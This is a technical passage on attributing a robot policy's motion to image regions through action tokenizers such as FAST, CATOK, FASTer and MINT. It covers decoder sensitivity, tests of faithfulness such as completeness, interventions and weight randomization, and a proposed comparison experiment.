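The swaps showed that each token affects only certain stages of the path, which the researchers take to confirm the intended ordering. But the zeroing schedule would produce this pattern even if the tokens had learned no meaningful order, because the network can't respond to a codeword that the decoder has already zeroed. The footprints by action dimension are better evidence, because the schedule doesn't depend on the action dimension.

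Both interventions also create inputs unlike those used in training. The zeroed codewords in training always form an unbroken run from the first position, whereas removing a token from the middle leaves a gap. Donor swaps avoid the gap, but a late token from another chunk may contradict the early tokens that stay in place. A small transformer trained to predict CATOK's tokens became more certain as it progressed through the sequence, which implies that later tokens depend strongly on earlier ones.

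CATOK's policy decodes each chunk in a single step instead of following the path over many steps. If that step begins at t = 0, where no codeword is zeroed, all 16 tokens act together rather than in stages. Attributions for the policy's actual motion should use the same single-step decoding.

The starting noise adds another complication, because the same tokens can decode to slightly different chunks. As with a policy that samples its tokens, both decodings should use the same random draw, and averaging over many draws gives the token's effect:

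$$R_n = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[g_{t,d}(c, x_0) - g_{t,d}\big(c_{[c_n=c'_n]}, x_0\big)\Big]$$

If noise gives a cell's decoded value a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two independent decodings of the same tokens has a standard deviation of 0.028. The noise probably has little effect when all the tokens are present, since CATOK's reconstructions are nearly perfect. It may matter more after a removal, because the network has to fill in missing information. Reporting how much the difference varies across noise draws would show whether it does.

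### How strongly a nonlinear decoder reacts

Yang and colleagues compared a nonlinear decoder with linear ones on LIBERO-Spatial, the part of the benchmark that varies the arrangement of objects. All three codes represent a chunk with 14 tokens of 256 levels each. Two use the cosine transform and principal components. The third uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the chunk's 112 values to 14 numbers and expands them again. They moved one token at a time by 1, 2 or 4 levels and calculated the perturbation gain, the size of the change in the chunk per level:

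$$G = \frac{\lVert \hat a(z+\delta) - \hat a(z)\rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

Here z contains the token levels, δ is the change in them, and â is the decoded chunk.

| Code | Gain for a move of 4 levels | Mean squared reconstruction error | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.0336 | 0.0083 | 80.0% |
| Cosine transform | 0.0337 | 0.0091 | 86.2% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0431 | 0.0053 | 82.7% |

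The autoencoder reconstructed motion most accurately but amplified a token change about 28% more than the linear codes did. An error in a token's score would therefore tend to produce a larger error in the credit map. The gain combines all 112 cells into one number, so it doesn't show which cells change.

It also doesn't show whether a Jacobian would have predicted the change. For a linear code, a token's gain is the length of its Jacobian column, and it is the same for every chunk and step size unless the token reaches the end of its range. For the autoencoder, the gain is an average over effects that may differ between chunks. Comparing the full pattern of change for steps of 1, 2 and 4 levels would test the Jacobian, since the three patterns are proportional if the decoder is nearly linear over that range.

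Yang and colleagues call their measure local, not causal. The largest move is only 0.16 standard deviations of the token's usual variation, whereas a switch between codewords can be much larger. The autoencoder also rounds each number separately and has no learned codebook, so its tokens have close neighbours, which codewords may not have. The cosine code omits FAST's byte-pair merging, so its gain doesn't include the shifts that occur when a merged token has the wrong length. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that this nonlinear decoder was more sensitive to small errors than two linear ones.

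### FASTer's action patches

Some learned codes have a structure that suggests what each token controls. FASTer groups action dimensions by physical meaning, with separate groups for hand position, hand orientation and the gripper. It also divides time into equal segments, and each combination of group and segment is a patch. An encoder compresses the patches into a grid of latent vectors, and residual quantization represents each vector with three tokens, one per level. Every token has a level, a time position and a position along the action dimension. On LIBERO, the grid has three levels, one time position and seven columns for the action dimensions, which gives 21 tokens.

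The grid has only one time position, so it provides no information about timing within the 20-step chunk. The versions for two-armed and whole-body robots have two time positions for 32 steps, which can at best separate the first half from the second.

The columns are more informative but don't guarantee which dimension a token affects. The decoder adds up the three levels at each grid position and passes the result through a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. The transformer lets every grid position influence every patch, so a token in the gripper's column can move the wrist. Training may still make most tokens act mainly on their own column. A researcher can check by replacing a token and calculating the share of the squared change that falls there:

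$$\frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{d \in \text{own column}} (\Delta A_{t,d})^2}{\sum_{t}\sum_{d} (\Delta A_{t,d})^2}$$

If this share is close to 1 for nearly all tokens and chunks, the column is a reasonable guide to the action dimension.

Stricter designs would make attribution easier but perform somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues also tested a purely convolutional tokenizer, in which a token's reach depends on the number and width of the layers. Success on LIBERO was 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for the combined network. Using one residual level instead of three would remove the need to divide credit between levels, but success with one level was 93.4%.

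FASTer's policy also predicts tokens in blocks of seven. On LIBERO, each block corresponds to one residual level, and the policy predicts all seven tokens in parallel. A token can't affect other tokens in its block, so effects through later tokens can occur only between levels.

### MINT's frequency scales

Huang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories*, order tokens by frequency instead. Their tokenizer, part of a system called MINT, arranges the tokens in K scales. The first scale has a single token, which they call the intent token, and later scales have more. Each scale's codewords pass through a learned projection φ_i, and the decoder adds the results:

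$$\hat f^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i(c_i)$$

During training, the decoder turns every partial sum into a chunk, starting with the first scale alone. The loss measures the distance between each chunk and the demonstration after a cosine transform. Slow components usually account for most of a motion, so the first scale can reduce its error most by encoding them.

This encourages an order without enforcing it. Every partial reconstruction has to match the whole spectrum, so the first token may also encode a sudden movement if doing so reduces the error. The transform itself changes little. Huang and colleagues write it without the usual weights, and for one action dimension the squared distance between two spectra is then

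$$\lVert F - F^{(k)} \rVert^2 = \frac{H}{2}\Big(\lVert A - A^{(k)}\rVert^2 + \varepsilon_0^2\Big)$$

where ε₀ is the error in the orthonormal coefficient 0. This is the ordinary squared distance between the motions, with extra weight on the average command. In their ablation, the frequency version of the loss achieved 93.4% on LIBERO's long tasks and a version without the transform 82.8%. If both versions used squared distances, the extra weight on the average would be the only difference between them, so something else may explain part of the gap.

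A researcher can't assume that the intent token's credit spreads smoothly over time, as it would for a low-frequency cosine coefficient. The scales also don't separate action dimensions. What MINT does offer is a set of partial sequences that the decoder has learned to decode. The contribution of scale k to a cell is

$$R^{(k)}_{t,d} = g_{t,d}\big(\hat f^{(k)}\big) - g_{t,d}\big(\hat f^{(k-1)}\big)$$

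From the second scale onwards, both terms come from inputs that occurred in training, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that removal creates. The contributions add up to the difference between the full motion and the motion decoded from the intent token alone. However, the order of the scales is fixed, and each interaction is assigned entirely to the later scale. In the product example with the baseline (1, 1), the first token would get 1 and the second would get 4.

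Huang and colleagues also performed a kind of donor swap with the whole policy. They took the intent token from a single demonstration of an unfamiliar task, fixed it as the policy's first token, and let the policy generate the rest. Success averaged 77%, compared with 17% for a policy fine-tuned on the same demonstration and 11% for replaying the recorded actions. The intent token has a large total effect, but this includes everything the policy did in response to it. Because the decoder can process the first scale alone, a researcher could decode the injected token by itself and compare the result with the full chunk. The difference in each cell would show what the policy's later tokens added.

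## How to test whether the recovered credit is faithful

A credit map is faithful if the changes in motion it predicts match the changes a researcher measures. For example, if the map gives the cup's handle 0.36 in one of the wrist's cells, covering the handle should lower that cell's command by 0.36. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for policies that write out their reasoning before acting. An observer can judge behavioural faithfulness from the recorded reasoning and actions, but mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions. In the paper's driving example, a policy is mechanistically faithful only if overwriting the intermediate decision "keep lane" with "turn right" makes the car turn right. A credit map is a claim about cause and effect, so it has to meet the mechanistic standard.

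### Two sources of error

Let M be the table of measured changes when a researcher alters an input, s the estimated changes in the coefficients or codewords, s* the true ones, and P the projection. The map's error is

$$P(s) - M = \underbrace{P(s) - P(s^*)}_{\text{score error}} + \underbrace{P(s^*) - M}_{\text{projection error}}$$

Score error arises when the attribution method is wrong about how the input changed the tokens. It includes mistakes in dividing a merged FAST token's score among its coefficients. Projection error is any error that remains when the method gets those changes right. It is usually nonzero for a learned code, but it is zero for a cosine code if s* contains the average change in every coefficient, including changes made through other tokens.

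### How each decoder passes on score errors

Take one action dimension under a cosine code. If e = s − s* is the error in its coefficient scores, the error in its timestep scores is E = Be, and

$$\sum_{t} E_t^2 = E^\top E = e^\top B^\top B\, e = e^\top e = \sum_k e_k^2$$

because BᵀB = I. The transform neither adds to the total squared error nor reduces it, but it does move error between timesteps. Two error patterns with the same total, in a chunk of four timesteps, show how much this can matter:

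| Errors in coefficients 0 to 3 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

In the second row, a method that slightly overestimates every coefficient puts 93% of the squared error on the first timestep. A researcher therefore can't tell which timesteps to trust from the overall accuracy of the coefficient scores. By contrast, independent errors of equal variance σ², which sampling noise may resemble, have covariance B(σ²I)Bᵀ = σ²I after projection, so every timestep has the same uncertainty.

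In a learned decoder, a small error e in the codewords becomes Je, where J is the Jacobian at that chunk. Applied to all errors of length 1, J produces an ellipsoid, and the lengths of its half-axes are the singular values of J. They limit how far an error can stretch or shrink:

$$\sigma_{\min}\lVert e\rVert \le \lVert J e\rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\lVert e\rVert$$

An orthonormal transform preserves the size of an error because all its singular values are 1. If a learned decoder's singular values range from 0.2 to 3, an error of 0.1 can become anything from 0.02 to 0.3, depending on its direction. In a residual code, errors in two codewords can also cancel when the codewords are added, so the map can look right even though the credit for the individual tokens is wrong.

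Large token changes add projection error. For a change Δ in the codewords,

$$g(c+\Delta) - g(c) = J\Delta + \rho, \qquad \lVert\rho\rVert \le \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where κ is the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes along the way. In the earlier example a = z₁z₂, moving from (2, 3) to (0, 0) lowers the cell by 6, while the Jacobian predicts a fall of 12. The remainder is 6, just under the bound of 6.5 (κ is 1 and the squared distance is 13). Doubling the size of a token change quadruples this bound.

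*PoLAR* (2026) describes measurements that could show this magnification for a policy's actual mistakes. For each wrong top prediction, it records the distance between the codewords of the predicted and target tokens. It then runs the policy with the target tokens and with the predicted ones, and measures the average distance per step between the resulting ten-step chunks. Plotting the second distance against the first would show how strongly token errors grow. But PoLAR's decoder takes the policy's hidden states as input, so the result would include the policy's own response to the changed tokens.

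### Completeness in every cell

The cheapest test needs a map S⁽ⁱ⁾ for every input region i. The researcher adds the maps up and compares the sum with the difference between two decoded chunks, one for the real input x and one for the baseline x′:

$$r_{t,d} = \sum_i S^{(i)}_{t,d} - \big[A_{t,d}(x) - A_{t,d}(x')\big]$$

The residual r should be zero in every cell, not just in total, because a surplus in one cell can cancel a deficit in another. The test suits methods designed to satisfy completeness, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Removal scores can fail it simply because two regions interact.

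Its blind spot is credit that has gone to the wrong region. Suppose the handle and the edge of the table both influence one joint, and their effects add. The handle raises coefficient 0 by 0.5 and lowers coefficient 1 by 0.4, as before. The table edge raises coefficient 0 by 0.5 and coefficient 1 by 0.4. An attribution method gets the sign of both coefficient-1 scores wrong:

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
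|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the handle | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Map for the table edge | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Sum of the maps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Measured effect of both regions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Measured effect of the handle alone | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Every residual is zero, yet the map predicted that covering the handle would change the start of the motion, and it changes the end instead. The map's squared error is 0.64, whereas a map of zeros would have a squared error of 0.41, the squared size of the true effect.

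### Altering an input

Only an intervention reveals that mistake. The researcher computes the map, replaces the region, lets the policy generate the tokens again, decodes them and compares the result with the prediction in each cell. With K shared random draws ω_k, the measured effect and the map's relative error are

$$M_{t,d} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[A_{t,d}(x,\omega_k) - A_{t,d}(x',\omega_k)\big], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\lVert S - M\rVert^2}{\lVert M\rVert^2}$$

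An ε of 0 is perfect, and a map of zeros scores 1. The handle's map scores 1.56. It is best to report ε separately for each action dimension, because a dimension with large values would dominate a combined score. Comparing one half of the random draws with the other shows how much of ε is sampling noise.

Image classification researchers often use a weaker version. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the deletion curve, which tracks a model's output as the highest-scoring inputs are replaced one after another, and the insertion curve, which starts from the baseline and restores them. A good attribution has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. For a credit map, the tracked output would be one cell. The curves test only the ranking of the regions, so multiplying every score by ten would not change either curve.

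Testing a map by altering inputs also has limits. If blurring the same region produced the map, the test will always agree with it, so the test needs to replace the region with something other than a blur or alter several regions together. If the handle and its shadow carry the same information, covering only one may have no effect, even though the policy uses both. The test also doesn't show which tokens carried the effect.

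### Altering a token

To test the projection alone, the researcher replaces one token, holds the others fixed, and decodes both sequences. The measured change in each cell should equal the predicted one:

$$g_{t,d}\big(c_{[c_n = c'_n]}\big) - g_{t,d}(c) \;\approx\; J_{(t,d),n}\,(c'_n - c_n)$$

With a cosine code and a replacement of the same length, the two sides must agree to numerical precision. Any gap means there is a bug, such as missing cosine weights or the wrong percentiles. The researcher has to exclude FAST sequences that fail to decode. With a learned decoder, the gap is the result the researcher should report, for near and distant codewords and for many chunks.

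Published versions of this test merge the cells into one number. *CAP* plots the mean squared action error against the number of wrong tokens at the end of the sequence. Chen and colleagues sample several sequences from the policy and record the largest decoded error. This is worth copying because an average can hide a few replacements that cause large errors.

This test never runs the policy, so a map built from meaningless scores would pass it. It also omits effects that act through later tokens, which Chan and Kao's token injections include.

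### Comparing equivalent token sequences

When several token sequences decode to one motion, their credit maps should agree. For K such sequences with maps S⁽ᵏ⁾ and average map S̄, the disagreement is

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert S^{(k)} - \bar S\rVert^2}{\lVert \bar S\rVert^2}$$

Learned codes may have few exact duplicates, but the test can use nearly identical motions instead. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) adds slight noise to action chunks, encodes them again and reports the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted tokens divided by the original length. When the noise level increased from 0.004 to 0.008, the rate rose from 0.313 to 1.445 for FAST and from 0.454 to 0.597 for binning. According to the paper, FAST's rate rose because the noise makes byte-pair encoding divide the coefficients differently. Slightly perturbing one chunk therefore produces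 many different FAST sequences for this test.

Agreement among the maps doesn't show that they are right, since they may all share the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap before and after adding noise to irrelevant parts of the image. The most stable kind, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, was based on the length of each image patch's feature vector. In a separate experiment, changes in this heatmap tracked changes in the action less closely than changes in the other two did.

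### Randomizing the model

A heatmap can look sensible without reflecting anything the model has learned. *Sparks of Explainability* recounts a 2018 result in which some explanation methods gave similar maps for a trained model and a randomized one. For a robot policy, the researcher replaces the policy's weights with random values, keeps the input and the tokens fixed, and correlates the two maps across cells:

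$$\varrho = \operatorname{corr}\big(S^{\text{trained}},\, S^{\text{random}}\big)$$

A high correlation between attributions from the trained policy and those from a copy with randomized weights disqualifies the method. A learned decoder must be randomized separately. With a cosine code, a smooth curve over time is weak evidence of faithfulness, because any scores confined to the lowest-frequency cosines produce a smooth, plausible curve. Shuffling the scores among image regions before projecting them gives a useful comparison.

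A low correlation shows that the map depends on the trained weights, and nothing more. The time-reversed map for the handle could pass.

### What studies of robot policies have measured

Researchers have often treated heatmaps as sufficient evidence on their own. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. It also tested such interpretations with counterfactuals. More recent work on robots does use interventions, but mostly measures their effect on whole actions or on task success.

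Zhang and colleagues' **Interventional Significance Score** targets the whole action. Their π0.5 policy predicts 16 timesteps of seven joint angles and a gripper command by flow matching, so there are no tokens. Each of N = 100 random masks keeps an image region with probability p and blurs it otherwise. If m_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 when mask k keeps region i and 0 when it blurs it, the score is

$$\mathrm{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^*\rVert^2$$

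where a* is the predicted chunk for the intact image and â⁽ᵏ⁾ the one for the masked image. They prove that this is an unbiased estimate of the average squared change when region i is blurred. That average includes the effects of whatever else was blurred at the same time. If only the handle matters, blurring it causes a squared change of 1, and each region is blurred half the time, then the handle scores 1 and every irrelevant region scores 0.5. The ranking is right, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but the scores can't serve as predicted changes and don't satisfy completeness.

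In one of two tests of the score, they altered the texture, geometry or patches of irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and correlated the change in the heatmap with the change in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights and 0.33 to 0.47 for feature-vector length. Their score is computed from action changes, so this comparison favors it. The comparison also doesn't check whether the heatmap highlights the right place.

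The other test uses the **Nuisance Mass Ratio**, the share of the heatmap's top k% that falls on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. Across 41 tasks, each with five random seeds and 25 trials per seed, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with task success, the strongest among five values of k. The mean success rate was 59% on the 18 tasks from training and 24% on the 23 new ones. An unfamiliar scene could both lower success and scatter the heatmap, so the correlation doesn't show that attention to the background caused the failures.

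Makowski and colleagues compared attribution methods on navigation models. Their removal method, the Interventional Significance Score, targeted the whole decoded path, while integrated gradients targeted token log-probability. The removal method had an advantage over integrated gradients when they counted the top 1% of pixels, but not when they counted the top half. A third method, Token Activation Map, targeted token logits. It located objects well for words like "stairs" but gave diffuse maps for "move forward", the kind of token that matters for motion.

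Blurring 90% of the models' remembered images reduced CorrectNav's success rate from 56.0% to 35.8% and AwareVLN's from 58.2% to 15.7%, although AwareVLN's predicted actions had appeared less sensitive to blurring than CorrectNav's. The sensitivity scores were scaled separately for each model, so this comparison is loose. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to judge an attribution map of motion by task success, because a policy can recover from a changed movement.

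An attribution method can also agree better with people without being much more faithful to the model. To measure faithfulness, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, masked the highlighted regions, measured the fall in the log-likelihood of the selected action, and subtracted the average fall under random masks. On one of their two benchmarks, their method scored 28.5 and the older Grad-CAM scored 27.8, but their overlap with regions relevant to the instruction was 42.4% and 28.6%. The study explained the probability of one selected action and did not break the action down into parts of the motion.

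Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, targeted task success. They blocked the attention of the action-generating part of the model to either the image or the text, and ran 200 episodes on each part of LIBERO. Success rates in percent were:

| Policy and blocked input | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
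| π0.5, image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

π0.5 needs direct access to the image while it generates actions, and OpenVLA needs the text even more. In a second experiment, painting background over the target object lowered average success by 76 points for π0.5 and by 48 for OpenVLA. OpenVLA lost more, 69 points, when the robot itself was painted over. These are strong effects, but a failed episode doesn't show which joint went wrong or when.

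Kim and Park tested attribution methods by replacing the inputs each one ranked highest and measuring how much task success fell. Their own ranking, computed from task success, caused a larger loss than a ranking by immediate action change (0.81 against 0.67 on a summary measure of lost success). Because they compared the rankings on task success, the result doesn't show that action-based scores describe motion poorly.

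A few studies come closer to single cells, all with continuous actions. *Habitat 2.0* (2021) made a separate heatmap for each of four action values, then averaged the three that described displacement. Kim and Choi's per-joint relevance covers one timestep at a time. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) computes Jacobians of a chunk of 32 timesteps by 7 dimensions, but combines the cells into translation, rotation and gripper groups, which removes the timing. *See like a Robot* (2026) takes gradients of the hand's motion over 25 steps, then intervenes by masking the 3D coordinates of the target object and the robot. Masking lowered success from 52.9% to 42.1%, which supports the heatmap's general location but not its individual values.

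### Inputs and tokens outside the training data

One objection to all these interventions is that they create unnatural inputs. A camera would not record a blurred handle in an otherwise sharp image, so the policy may react to the strangeness of the picture rather than to the missing handle. The same objection applies to altered token sequences.

One response is to vary the replacement. Kim and Park's rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 between their four kinds of replacement, and the top three inputs overlapped by 86% to 93%. They accept that the size of the scores depends on the replacement and may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs, so they rely on rankings. This limitation is more serious for a credit map, because its entries are supposed to be sizes, in radians or metres per second.

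Another reply is to show that blocking other pathways does little harm. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, blocking only π0.5's access to the instruction lowered performance by 1.3 points on average, while blocking its essential pathway lowered it by 95.9. For OpenVLA, blocking access to a newline character lowered performance by 0.4 points, compared with 70.5 for the essential pathway. Blocking attention is therefore not destructive in itself. But blocking a whole image is a much larger disturbance than blocking a newline, and Shi and colleagues claim only that the pathways are necessary under this intervention. Yao and colleagues' subtraction of random masks is a better-matched control, because random masks disturb the image in a similar way to the masks being tested.

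In simulation, a more direct remedy is to remove the object and render the scene again. The new image has no blur or grey patches, but a table without the cup may still be unusual for a policy told to pick up the cup.

Frehr and colleagues warn that setting frequency components to zero can create artefacts in explanations, but in their setting a trained network processes the altered signal. FAST decodes with an inverse cosine transform, which has no training data, so no list of coefficients can be out of distribution for it. With FAST, this warning therefore applies only when the policy reads the altered tokens and continues from them. With a learned decoder, it also applies to the decoding step.

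### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have traced an input's influence through the action tokens to individual joints at individual timesteps and then checked the result by intervention. CAP comes close by perturbing the observation and measuring the error in the decoded actions, but it assigns no credit and reports a single error for the whole chunk.

The materials exist. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* trains policies with binning, FAST, OAT and its own learned code, CATOK, in one framework. Average success on LIBERO was 95.5% with FAST and 95.9% with CATOK, so a difference in faithfulness between these two would be hard to blame on one policy being worse. A suitable comparison would run as follows:

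1. Train the same architecture on the same data with FAST, with the cosine code without byte-pair merging, and with CATOK, using several random seeds for each.
2. Choose 200 states from the approach, grasp and placement stages. For each, render the scene as it is and with one of four things removed or altered: the target object, a distractor, a shadow and a patch of background.
3. Generate 100 token sequences for each image with shared random draws, decode them, and record the measured effect M in every cell. Use length-constrained generation for FAST and the same starting noise for CATOK.
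4. Estimate the token changes s cheaply, from the policy's probabilities with earlier tokens held fixed. For merged tokens, compare only candidates of the same length. Project s to obtain the map.
5. Project the measured average changes s* as well, with the cosine transform for the first two codes and the Jacobian for CATOK.

Two relative errors then separate the sources:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{map}} = \frac{\lVert P(s) - M\rVert^2}{\lVert M\rVert^2}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{proj}} = \frac{\lVert P(s^*) - M\rVert^2}{\lVert M\rVert^2}$$

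For both cosine codes, ε_proj must be zero when s* and M come from the same draws, so computing it also checks the software. Any error in their maps then comes from the scores, and the difference in error between merged and unmerged tokens shows how much error merging adds. For CATOK, ε_proj measures the error that the Jacobian introduces even with perfect scores. CATOK's map could still be more faithful if its token scores were accurate enough to compensate for this error. If so, token scores that are easy to estimate would matter more for attribution than a linear decoder.

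The experiment would need 100,000 chunks per policy. At the 750 milliseconds that π0-FAST takes for each, that is about 21 hours of computing.
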